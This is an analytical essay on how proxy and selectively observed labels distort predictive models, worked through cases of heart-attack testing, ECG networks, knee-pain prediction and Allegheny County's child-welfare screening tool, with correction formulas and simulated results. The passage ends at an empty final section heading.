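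Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an adverse event, so testing everybody would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which made up 0.75%.

Doctors might have recognised the danger but not tested for a heart attack because the patient was too frail for an invasive procedure. The researchers had already excluded people aged 80 or over, people with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, and untested patients with signs of heart damage at the visit. They then looked at whether patients had an ECG, which a doctor who suspects a heart attack will order even for someone too frail for a stent, because it is cheap, harmless and helps in choosing drugs. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 19% of patients had neither a heart attack test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of those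 patients had an adverse event. Their doctors do not seem to have considered a heart attack.

Comparing the teams that assess patients on arrival gives more direct evidence. Some teams' patients get more tests than others', and a patient's team depends on when they arrive. The researchers compared 3,951 shifts, adjusting for the hour, day of the week and season. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no less likely to die within a year. Among the riskiest fifth of patients, though, the estimated death rate was 2.6 percentage points lower in the highest-testing shifts than in the lowest, a 34% reduction.

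That effect looks too large. The study's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) estimates how much shifts change the chance of a test. By a rough calculation from that estimate, 100 extra tests on patients with a predicted risk of 32%, about the average in the top fifth, would prevent about 20 deaths within a year. Based on the table, about 43 of those tests would be positive. The study assumes elsewhere that a stent removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage, so even if every untreated blockage were fatal, treating 43 of them would prevent only about 11 deaths. The standard error of the main coefficient is nearly half the coefficient's size, so the true effect could easily be much smaller. The shift comparison is therefore better evidence that more testing helps high-risk patients than of how many lives it saves.

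Estimates of how many more patients doctors should test also vary widely. Testing high-risk patients at the rate of the quarter of shifts with the highest testing rates would add tests equal to 15.6% of the current number. Counting every risk group in which tests were cost-effective raises the figure to 99.5%. With the 15.6% increase, total testing would still fall by 47%, because doctors would stop testing so many low-risk patients.

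The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the country. Of the tests done, 52.6% were poor value, and the number of missing tests was at least 17.9% of the number done. This evidence is weaker because it comes from insurance claims, which lack ECGs and laboratory results.

### Which assumptions matter most

The model learned from selective labels, but the conclusion about doctors does not depend on its accuracy. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use it only to pick out groups of patients, and then judge each group by what happened to the patients in it. A less accurate model would find fewer of the doctors' mistakes, but it would not make correct decisions look like mistakes, provided that the outcomes are a fair test.

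That condition is fairly safe to assume for low-risk patients. The researchers treat a stent or bypass as proof of a blockage, so if cardiologists sometimes insert unnecessary stents, the true yield of testing is even lower than the measured yield.

The study's formal argument for under-testing also assumes that adverse events with causes other than a blockage are equally common in every group. But the model gives high scores to people with long medical histories, who may be more likely to die within a month for other reasons. Deaths made up nearly half of the events in the riskiest quarter. When only cardiac events are counted, including heart attacks confirmed by troponin, the rate in that quarter was still 4.9%, more than twice the guideline's limit for all events together. The data omit events treated at other hospitals, which makes the recorded rates too low.

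The shift comparison depends on the assumption that the arrival team affects survival only through these tests. A team alert to heart attacks might also get patients seen faster or watched more closely. Patients in different shifts were similar in age, sex, income and heart disease, but comparing recorded characteristics cannot rule out other differences in care. The researchers say that only a randomised trial would make a stronger case.

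If they are right, the doctor's decision to test would be a bad label for a model. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients. A model trained on testing decisions would learn to give chest pain the same excessive weight. The model would also be too simple, because when the researchers fitted models of varying complexity, the one that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224.

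### When a harmless ECG looks dangerous

Selective testing can make a model inaccurate for untested patients. It can also reverse the model's ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

Some blockages leave clear traces on an ECG and others leave none. Call the second kind hidden. In the whole population, a model that sees only the ECG can't predict hidden cases, which simply add the same amount to everyone's risk. But a patient with a normal ECG usually gets catheterised only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among patients with the same ECG, Bayes' rule gives

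odds of hidden disease if tested = overall odds × (chance of a test with hidden disease / chance of a test without it).

When the ECG looks alarming, doctors test nearly everyone, so the ratio is close to 1. When it looks normal, the ratio can be large. The model then learns that a normal ECG is a sign of disease, which is true only among tested patients.

One of the paper's simulations shows how large this effect can be. About 32% of patients have hidden disease, regardless of their ECG. Among the rest, the chance of visible disease rises from 5% with the most normal ECG to 35% with the most abnormal. A clinical warning sign is present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal ECG and 90% of those with the most abnormal. The resulting shares of patients with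 either kind of disease are as follows.

| ECG | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested column perfectly would rate patients with a normal ECG as higher risk than patients with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, its AUC was 0.38, worse than guessing. A model trained on visible disease alone scored 0.64 against the same outcome. The ranking did not reverse when testing was random or when only a small share of cases was hidden.

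Schubert and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real patients. They took three neural networks pre-trained on large collections of ECGs and trained them further to predict which catheterised patients at an American hospital would get a stent or bypass. The AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77 for catheterised patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 for adverse events among patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test.

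They also trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone catheterisation and had detailed diagnoses. Each model learned a different definition of the disease. The researchers then applied all the models to the untested Americans.

| Diagnosis the model learned | AUC for that diagnosis in Chongqing | AUC for adverse events in untested Americans |
|---|---|---|
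| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Heart attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart that doesn't kill a detectable amount of muscle, and the ECG is often normal. Untested patients in the top tenth of the angina model's scores had an adverse event rate of 5.7%, compared with 34.3% in the bottom tenth. The model for any acute coronary syndrome combined the signals for heart attack and unstable angina, so patients with its highest and lowest scores were at higher risk than those in the middle.

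These results fit the theory but could have other explanations. The angina model counted patients with other kinds of heart attack as negative cases, so it may have learned that an ECG typical of a heart attack means "not angina". That alone could reverse its ranking. The untested patients were also very ill, with 4.6% dying within 30 days, compared with 0.4% of untested patients in the earlier study. Many of those deaths must have been unrelated to a missed blockage, and a failing heart can produce an abnormal ECG for other reasons. The simulation shows that selective testing can cause the reversal, but the hospital data don't establish how much of the observed reversal it caused.

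### What tested patients can never reveal

With unlimited records of tested patients, a developer could learn exactly how common disease is among tested patients of every kind, but not among untested patients. In the riskiest fifth of the heart attack study, doctors tested 38.3% of patients, and 42.9% of the tests were positive. If none of the untested patients had a blockage, the rate for the whole group was 0.383 × 42.9%, or 16.4%. If all of them did, it was 78.1%. Both rates fit the test results equally well, so no method can choose between them from those results alone.

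The range narrows if we assume that doctors tend to test the sicker patients among those who look alike in the database. The rate among the untested is then at most 42.9%, and so is the overall rate. That is still a wide range for a clinic deciding whom to test.

The usual statistical remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested, as in the example of the 58 blockages. This works if the database contains everything that influenced both testing and disease, and if every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. In their simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried weights based on the ECG alone, and the AUC stayed at 0.38. Patients with the same ECG all got the same weight, so the disease rate among tested patients with any given ECG did not change. Weights that also used the clinical warning sign raised the AUC to 0.64. A hospital could use such weights only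 if it had recorded the signs that worried its doctors.

Otherwise, researchers need information about patients whom doctors would not have tested. Testing a small random sample would provide it directly. Comparing shifts provides information only about patients whom some teams would test and others wouldn't, not about those whom every team would send home. Treatment changes what happens to tested patients later, so their later outcomes can't stand in for those of untested patients.

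Later information can reveal some diseases that doctors missed at first, such as strokes. Philip and Ozkaya (2024) use such information to study missed strokes in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*. They find that doctors in Florida miss strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they test Black patients less. A heart attack can leave less evidence, especially if the patient recovers at home or dies without an examination.

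Schubert and colleagues advise training on a diagnosis that the model's inputs can reveal, such as a fully blocked artery for an ECG model. This requires records that distinguish the types of disease, and it changes what the model predicts. In the simulation, the model trained on visible disease ranked untested patients as well as the model with ideal weights did, but its predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases. A low score from such a model means the ECG shows no blockage, and a doctor who reads it as "no heart attack" may send home someone with unstable angina.

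### Asking patients about their knees

A developer can sometimes avoid relying on the doctor's judgment by asking the patient. Osteoarthritis of the knee is a common cause of pain, and doctors usually grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients and patients with low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade. The grade's validity is unknown, and it may miss damage that causes pain. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, describes the usual inference, which is that the knees are equally bad and the extra pain must be "inside their heads", resulting from stress, for instance.

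*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical article, uses as its case study a model that Pierson and colleagues built in 2021 to address this gap. They trained the model to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the radiologists' grades. Training it to reproduce the grades would have automated the radiologists' judgment, along with anything they overlooked.

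The data came from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people. The network learned to use each knee's X-ray to predict its pain score on a standard questionnaire, as well as 19 features that radiologists look for. Unlike heart attack tests, the labels did not depend on a doctor's suspicion, because researchers routinely collected X-rays and pain scores from participants.

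The researchers measured the racial gap by fitting

pain = c + k · severity + d · G + error,

where G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others. The number d is the difference in average pain between the groups at the same severity. They compared it with the gap before any allowance for severity. Allowing for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). Allowing for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. If the original gap had been 10 points on the pain scale, 9.1 points would remain with the first measure and 5.7 with the second.

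### Whether the pain was in the knee

Pain can have causes outside the knee, including stress, depression and illness elsewhere in the body, which could make a pain score a worse label than a radiologist's grade. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that the researchers tried to settle the question by giving the model only X-rays. The argument is that stress doesn't show on an X-ray, so whatever the model uses to predict pain must be in the knee. Mullainathan concludes that the pain was "in their knees all along".

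To see when this is right, we can write reported pain as K + O, where K is pain that comes from the knee and O is everything else, including differences in how people use the questionnaire. If O is unrelated to the image, it is the harmless kind of error in a numerical outcome and cannot make one knee look worse than another. A subjective label can therefore work well even when each answer is noisy.

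Restricting the model to X-rays doesn't guarantee that its predictions reflect only damage to the knee. An X-ray may also show bone shape and density, body weight and even the type of X-ray machine, all of which can be related to race or income. A network could use these clues to recognise groups that report more pain and raise its predictions for them, whatever the state of their knees. Its scores would then shrink the gap in the equation above, because severity would already contain part of the effect of G.

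Comparing a person's two knees helps separate these explanations, since race, income and stress are the same for both. If the knee with the higher score usually hurts more, the scores reflect something about the knee itself. Radiologists could also look for the image features that produce high scores and check whether they correspond to damage that the standard scale doesn't measure.

The phrase "in their knees all along" overstates the result even on the most favourable reading, because 57% of the gap in pain remained after allowing for the network's predictions. Some of the remaining gap may come from damage that X-rays don't show well, such as torn cartilage, and some from outside the knee. The result is still good evidence that knees with the same grade can differ in ways that affect pain. It therefore undermines the inference that an unexplained gap in pain has a psychological cause,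 because that inference assumed the grades measured everything in the knee that could hurt.

Whether reported pain is a good label also depends on the decision. If a doctor wants to know how much someone is suffering, the patient's answer is close to the target outcome, and a scan could not prove it wrong. A surgeon deciding whether to replace a knee needs to predict how much the operation would help, which depends on K and hardly at all on O. If a model gave higher scores to patients under stress, some of them could have surgery that leaves their pain unchanged. Relying on the radiologists' grades, however, could lead surgeons to turn away people whose knees are causing their pain. To find out which mistake is more common, researchers would need to compare pain before and after surgery in patients for whom the two measures disagree.

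## Foster care placement as a measure of harm to a child

Young children often can't tell anyone what happens to them at home, so child protection agencies depend on other people to call a hotline. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether to investigate each report ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). They make more than 80 of these decisions a day, often before anyone has spoken to the family. Since August 2016 they have also had a risk score from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

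The tool searches the county's records for everyone named in a report. These records cover earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services, among other things. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20. Each point covers 5% of the cases used to build the scale, so a score of 20 puts a child in the riskiest 5%. If a report names several children, the screener sees the highest score. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they conclude about the home.

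According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), by 2024 the default was to investigate if the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 lived in the household. The default was not to investigate if the score was 12 or less and all the children were at least 7. Supervisors could override either default, and regularly did.

The county wants to find children at risk of serious abuse or neglect (the target outcome, Y*), but the model was trained to predict foster care placement.

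### What the tool has predicted

The first version had two models. One predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years of a screener dismissing the first report (re-referral). The other predicted whether a judge would order the child's removal to foster care within two years of an investigation (placement). The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

Before the tool, 53% of children whose first report a screener dismissed were reported again within two years. But Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) point out in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly about the same complaint. They add that Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage, and that the re-referral scores added no information about which children would be treated for injuries. Re-referral also depended on the county's own decision,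 since it was an outcome only for children whose first report had been dismissed. Pennsylvania then widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and the number of reports rose. The county dropped the re-referral model from version 2, which it introduced in December 2018.

The developers of the hotline screening tool chose to predict foster care placement, which happened to 13% of investigated children before the tool was introduced. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for this choice. First, placement is directly observable, and the developers considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, screeners don't make placement decisions, which lowers the risk of a feedback loop in which staff bring about the outcome that the score predicts.

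Foster care placement depends on decisions by the authorities. An investigator has to find the danger, the county has to ask for removal, and a judge has to agree. Some children who come to serious harm stay at home, and some who enter foster care would have been safe without it. Screeners also influence placement indirectly, because an agency is unlikely to remove a child whom nobody has visited. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the model may be predicting the system's response instead of the underlying danger.

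Allegheny County has not always distinguished foster care placement from harm when describing its tool. Allegheny County (2019) described the tool as predicting whether a child will "later experience a foster care placement". The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, online in October 2026, presents the tool as still in use and describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 account still gives court-ordered removal as the outcome, so unless the county has since changed the model, the web page describes the score as a prediction of harm (Y*) when the model actually predicts removal (Y).

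The tool has also drawn legal complaints. A lawyer for several families says the US Justice Department opened an investigation into possible discrimination against disabled people, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* The department declined to comment.

### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest asking which worries about the tool would remain if the county had an oracle that always knew whether a child would enter foster care. They call this thought experiment the oracle test. Better predictions could resolve the worries that disappear, but for the rest, the county needs to change something other than the model's accuracy.

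They give four examples of remaining worries. Placement may match real maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others, because rates of reporting, screening and investigation differ by race. Screeners may also have good reasons to investigate a family whose child no judge would remove. The oracle's predictions don't include why a child will enter care, or whether any kind of help would prevent it.

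The test helps interpret one of the researchers' own results. They rebuilt the first placement model and checked its calibration on investigated children. Among those with a score of 20, about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children later entered foster care. Judged by placement, the model overestimated white children's risk relative to Black children's, and the researchers considered recalibrating the scores separately for each group.

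A model that predicted placements perfectly would have no calibration gap between Black and white children. But if the authorities remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, that model would reproduce the disparity, and recalibrating the real model to match placements would make it less accurate about harm. If the authorities remove children in equal danger at the same rate regardless of race, recalibration would correct a real error. Placement records are consistent with both possibilities.

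### Checking the scores against hospital records

To check the scores against something other than the agency's own decisions, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked them to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 would mean the score was unrelated to such visits.

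| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The researchers included cancer as a placebo outcome because maltreatment shouldn't cause it. They found no strong correlation between cancer and the tool's scores, and took this as a sign that the tool picks out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

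The injury figures are evidence that a high score indicates more than a high chance of agency involvement, but the results for cancer, the placebo outcome, weaken that evidence. For children who aren't Black, the cancer ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), higher than their ratio for abusive injury. Something other than maltreatment, such as how readily a family uses this hospital, may therefore explain part of the link between scores and injuries.

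All the injury ratios were lower for Black children. This may be because placement is a worse measure of harm for them, but there are other explanations. For example, the ratio compares children within a group, so it would also be lower if Black children with low scores had more injuries than other children with low scores.

An investigation could also weaken the link. If a caseworker visits a family with a score of 20 and makes the child safer, the injury never happens, and the high score looks like a mistake.

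### Two possible outcomes for every child

A decision to investigate can change what happens to a child and also what the county finds out about it. To keep these effects apart, statisticians use counterfactual outcomes. A counterfactual outcome is what would happen under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. (Many papers call it a potential outcome.)

Let T be 1 if the county investigates and 0 if it doesn't. Each child has two target outcomes. Y*₁ is whether the child would come to serious harm with an investigation, and Y*₀ is whether the child would without one. Each child also has two proxies, Y₁ and Y₀, which are what would be recorded in each case. The county sees only one of these four values, the proxy that goes with the decision it made.

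*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* allows the rates of false and missed records to differ between decisions. With t standing for 0 or 1, the straight line from the first section becomes two lines:

P(Yₜ = 1 | x) = aₜ + (1 − aₜ − bₜ) · P(Y*ₜ = 1 | x).

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that among investigated families the record misses 20% of serious harm and 5% of the other children enter care anyway. Among families that nobody investigates, the record misses 70%, and the false rate is 1%. Now take family A, in which the child has a 30% risk of serious harm without an investigation and a 10% risk with one, because the visit would lead to help. The recorded rates for families like this are

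without an investigation: 0.01 + 0.29 × 30% = 9.7%,

with an investigation: 0.05 + 0.75 × 10% = 12.5%.

The investigation cuts the danger by two-thirds, but in the records it appears to increase it.

The Allegheny models have a related problem. Because of selective labels, the developers trained them only on investigated cases (46,503 of the 76,964 records in the 2018 paper). The tool therefore estimates the chance of Y₁, placement if the county investigates. Suppose the child in family B has a 20% risk whether or not anyone visits. A perfect model of Y₁ would give B a 20% chance of placement and A 12.5%. A county that followed the model and had time for one visit would choose B, where the visit changes nothing, and miss the chance to protect the child in A.

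### Correcting for errors and past decisions together

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* trains a separate model for each decision. It uses one part of the data to estimate the error rates, another to work out how people made past decisions, and a third to train the model.

Investigated families differ from the rest, so the analyst reweights them, as researchers can do with tested heart patients. The analyst estimates how likely each kind of family was to get decision t, and weights each case by

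w(x) = P(T = t) / P(T = t | x).

If the county investigates half of all reports but only 20% of those about a certain kind of family, each investigated family of that kind counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. If it investigates 80% of reports about another kind of family, each investigated family of that kind counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. After weighting, the investigated families have the same mix of characteristics as all reported families.

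The correction for recording errors changes the loss, which is the penalty that a model tries to keep small during training. Let ℓ(f, y) be the penalty for predicting f when the outcome is y. For squared error it is (f − y)². The analyst would like to use ℓ(f, Y*) but only has Y. The solution, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013 for data without decisions, is to replace ℓ with a corrected loss, L. Leaving out the subscript t,

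L(f, 1) = [(1 − a) · ℓ(f, 1) − b · ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − a − b),

L(f, 0) = [(1 − b) · ℓ(f, 0) − a · ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

To check that this works, suppose the child did come to harm. The record is 1 with probability 1 − b and 0 with probability b, so the average corrected loss is

(1 − b) · L(f, 1) + b · L(f, 0).

When we substitute the two formulas, the coefficients of ℓ(f, 0) are −b(1 − b) and +b(1 − b), which cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(f, 1) add up to (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b. Dividing by 1 − a − b leaves ℓ(f, 1), the loss on the true outcome. If the child did not come to harm, the record is 1 with probability a and 0 with probability 1 − a. The terms in ℓ(f, 1) then cancel, and the same division leaves ℓ(f, 0).

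For example, with the error rates for investigated families (a = 0.05, b = 0.20), squared error and a prediction of 0.3, the ordinary loss is 0.49 if the outcome is 1 and 0.09 if it is 0. The corrected loss is about 0.597 if the record shows a placement and 0.063 if it does not. For a child who came to harm, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.597 + 0.2 × 0.063 ≈ 0.49, which matches the ordinary loss for an outcome of 1.

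With squared error, a flexible model and plenty of data, the corrected loss gives the same answer as predicting the proxy and then inverting the linear relationship. The correction also works with other losses, and it fits the model to the target outcome throughout training. Like the simpler method, it adds noise when the records are inaccurate. For the uninvestigated families in the example, 1 − a − b is only 0.29, so dividing by it makes chance variation in the records more than three times as large.

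The method assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone who gets the same decision. As with heart attack tests, the weights also require that every kind of family has some chance of either decision, and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome (an assumption called ignorability). The hotline probably comes close to meeting the first of these two requirements. In the tool's first year, screeners sent more than a quarter of even the lowest-scoring reports for investigation and dismissed some of the highest-scoring ones.

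The data are less likely to be complete. Screeners hear a caller describe what happened, but the first version of the tool used no information about the allegation. Version 2 added the type of allegation, but a database entry of "physical abuse" leaves out much of what a caller might say.

### Where the error rates come from

Each straight line has two unknowns, a and b, so an analyst can work them out from two known points on the line, which the paper calls anchors. Menon and colleagues used two of these anchors, the extremes, to estimate constant error rates. A minimum anchor is someone with no risk, whose prediction must be a, and a maximum anchor is someone certain to have the event, whose prediction must be 1 − b.

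A base-rate anchor is the average true risk in the whole population, which might come from a survey. Suppose the lowest prediction for uninvestigated families is 1%, their average recorded rate is 3.9%, and a survey puts the true rate at 10%. Then a is 0.01, the slope is (0.039 − 0.01)/0.10 = 0.29, and b is 0.70. Most pairs of anchors are enough to determine both a and b, but a minimum anchor adds nothing if a is already known, nor does a maximum anchor if b is known.

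Reliable anchors would be hard to find for the hotline because no kind of family is certain to harm a child. Vaithianathan and colleagues say true maltreatment rates are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, so there is no trustworthy base rate either.

An analyst could still try several values for the share of harm that the record misses. If the record misses 70% of harm in uninvestigated families but the analyst assumes 50%, family A's estimated risk without an investigation is 17.8% instead of the true 30%. If the analyst assumes 80%, the estimate is 45.8%. The estimated benefit of a visit is then 8 or 36 percentage points, instead of the true 20. In both cases family A still gains more than family B, so the analyst would choose the right family to visit. That holds only if the same error rates apply to both families.

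### Tests on simulated and real data

Guerdan and his co-authors first tested the method on simulated data, in which they knew what would have happened under either decision. They did not test it on Allegheny's records. The table shows how often models trained on 60,000 cases correctly classified the true outcome without intervention, for three combinations of error rates.

| What the model learned from | a = 0, b = 0.4 | a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | a = 0.4, b = 0 |
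|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, ignoring decisions | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| True outcome, ignoring decisions | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Proxy, separate model for each decision | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Full correction, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Full correction, known error rates | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| True outcome, separate model for each decision | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

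Fixing only one problem was often not enough. Even a model trained on perfect outcomes got only about 61% right when it ignored decisions, because it learned an average of what happens with and without intervention. The middle column, where false and missed records are equally common, is an exception. A 50% cut-off needs no adjustment there, so the uncorrected model for each decision did best and the correction only added noise.

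Estimating the error rates lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 percentage points, even though the simulation satisfied the minimum and maximum anchors exactly. Reweighting with estimated rates didn't reliably help. A version without reweighting scored 72.4%, 67.4% and 65.9%.

The researchers then used data from two randomised trials. In one, Oregon had expanded public health insurance by lottery, and the models predicted whether people would be newly diagnosed with a chronic condition. In the other, the models predicted unemployment among people offered job training. The researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true, then falsified some of them for people not offered the programme. They also made the models' training data less random, for instance by removing lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line.

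Nobody knows what would have happened to each person under the other decision, so the researchers checked only whether the models correctly estimated the programme's average effect. When given the correct error rates, the corrected models did about as well as models trained on the original outcomes. However, a model that estimates the average effect correctly can still mispredict who benefits.

The results with estimated error rates depended heavily on the anchors. In the Oregon data, the highest true risk without insurance was about 85%, so the maximum anchor, which assumes a highest risk of 100%, was false. If the records had contained no errors, an analyst using that anchor would have attributed the gap between 85% and 100% to missed cases and set b to 15%. This would have changed a correct prediction of 40% to 47%. Combining a minimum anchor with the base rate worked well, but the researchers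 knew the base rate from the true outcomes, which they were treating as unavailable.

### Using screeners' decisions as the label

*Leveraging expert consistency to improve algorithmic decision support* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2021) proposes another approach, in which a model learns from experts' decisions in cases where the experts agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. This approach doesn't require estimating error rates.

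Suppose a caller says that a toddler has fresh bruises and is alone with the man who caused them. Any screener would send an investigator. If the child's grandmother takes her in that night, she never enters foster care, and a model trained to predict placement learns that reports like this one carry little risk. A model trained on the screeners' shared decision learns that such reports need investigation. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, describe the general case, in which people recognise a real danger that the proxy misses.

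However, experts can agree and still be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which agencies were more likely to investigate Black children than white children even when the Black children were at lower risk. If every screener has that tendency, they will agree about many of those families, and the model will learn their bias as expertise. It would also learn a prejudice that supervisors share. A model trained this way also can't detect a type of danger that all the screeners overlook.

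It can be hard to establish that experts agree. If only one screener handles each report, an analyst has to infer from similar reports what the others would have decided. Allegheny's screeners and supervisors also work in the same place, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe their decisions as intertwined, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who decide independently. Experts also disagree in some respects. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova) found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation.

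A county could check the cases on which screeners agree against an outcome that its own staff don't decide, such as injuries treated in hospital. If screeners agree that a group of families is dangerous, but the children have no more of these injuries than other children, either the investigations are preventing injuries or the screeners are making the same mistake. To tell which, the county would need to know what would have happened without the investigations.

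### How screeners used the scores

Screeners relied only weakly on the tool in its first year, although some people had feared that they would always follow its scores. Before seeing the score, each screener rated the child's risk and immediate safety from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. Across 11,157 reports, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the final decisions followed these ratings much more closely than they followed the tool's scores, and that the ratings had no clear relationship with the scores. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the investigations that the tool labelled "mandatory", and some did so more often than others.

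Judged by the tool's measure of risk, Allegheny's staff were making many mistakes before it was introduced. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu object that judging people this way assumes that the proxy is the right goal. Workers have told researchers that they override the tool's scores partly because they are looking for immediate danger, while the tool forecasts placement over two years.

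Suppose a screener sends ten low-scoring reports for investigation and only one of the children enters foster care. An evaluator who uses placement to judge whether a child was in danger will count the other nine reports as false alarms. If three of those nine children were in danger and the investigation led to help that kept them safely at home, the evaluator has counted three of the screener's correct decisions as errors. Training staff to follow the score more closely would then make their decisions worse.

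During the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions were closer to the correct scores than to the ones they saw. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services takes this as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much.

The finding shows that screeners could resist a wrong score, presumably because they had the caller's account and could look up many of the same records. It is weaker evidence that they could detect errors in the label. When the software miscalculated the chance of placement, screeners could use their other information to notice that the score was wrong. If placement is itself a biased measure of harm, a correctly calculated score will contain that bias, and screeners who share the bias will have no reason to object to the score.

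Screeners also didn't know which data the tool used or how much each item counted, according to 2022 interviews by Kawakami and colleagues that the department summarises. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to find out. Screeners used the details of the allegation to explain what was happening in the family, and relied on or overruled the score accordingly. Some felt under pressure to follow the score.

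In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When workers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for context. They had no objection in principle to using such tools, but they rarely changed a decision to match a score.

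Predicting something closer to the workers' own goal might not change this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial of a tool that recommended the job programme with the best estimated effect for each unemployed person. The tool made the kind of counterfactual estimate that family A needed, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

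The Allegheny tool changed some decisions, particularly after the first year. The department reports that among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the racial gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. These reductions are substantial, but they measure the agency's decisions. Treating children with the same score alike is fair only if that score indicates the same level of danger for Black and white children.

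A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, also looked at hospital stays for children's injuries, an outcome that child welfare staff don't control. Grimon and Mills randomised whether workers could consult a similar score. According to the department, access to the score cut the racial gap in these hospital stays by 56% and the racial gap in investigations by 50%.

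## What the cases share and where they differ

A county can test how well a model predicts foster care placement by comparing the model's past predictions with later placements, but it has no such test for the assumption that placement is a good measure of harm. In 2023 Guerdan and colleagues built a framework around this difference, and it applies to hospitals, courts and employers as well as child abuse hotlines.

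They divide the building of a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer estimates the target outcome for every past case. The estimate, Ŷ*, can draw on one or more proxies, the predictors x, the decision somebody made at the time, and facts such as race that the finished model may not use. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model f to forecast Ŷ* from x. The total error for one person is then

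f(x) − Y* = (f(x) − Ŷ*) + (Ŷ* − Y*).

Held-out data contain Ŷ*, so we can use them to measure the first bracket, but measuring the second requires observing Y*. For example, the method that learns from call screeners uses their decision as Ŷ* where they agree and the placement record in all other cases. A held-out test would show how well the model predicts that mixture, but not how well the mixture measures danger to a child.

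Guerdan and colleagues compared ten methods from research on computer-aided decisions. Five use the proxy outcome Y directly as Ŷ*, their estimate of the outcome of interest, and only two try to correct measurement error. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly argue that a score on a benchmark, a standard dataset for ranking models, measures at best how a model performs on that dataset, and that any wider claim needs further assumptions.

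### The seven cases compared

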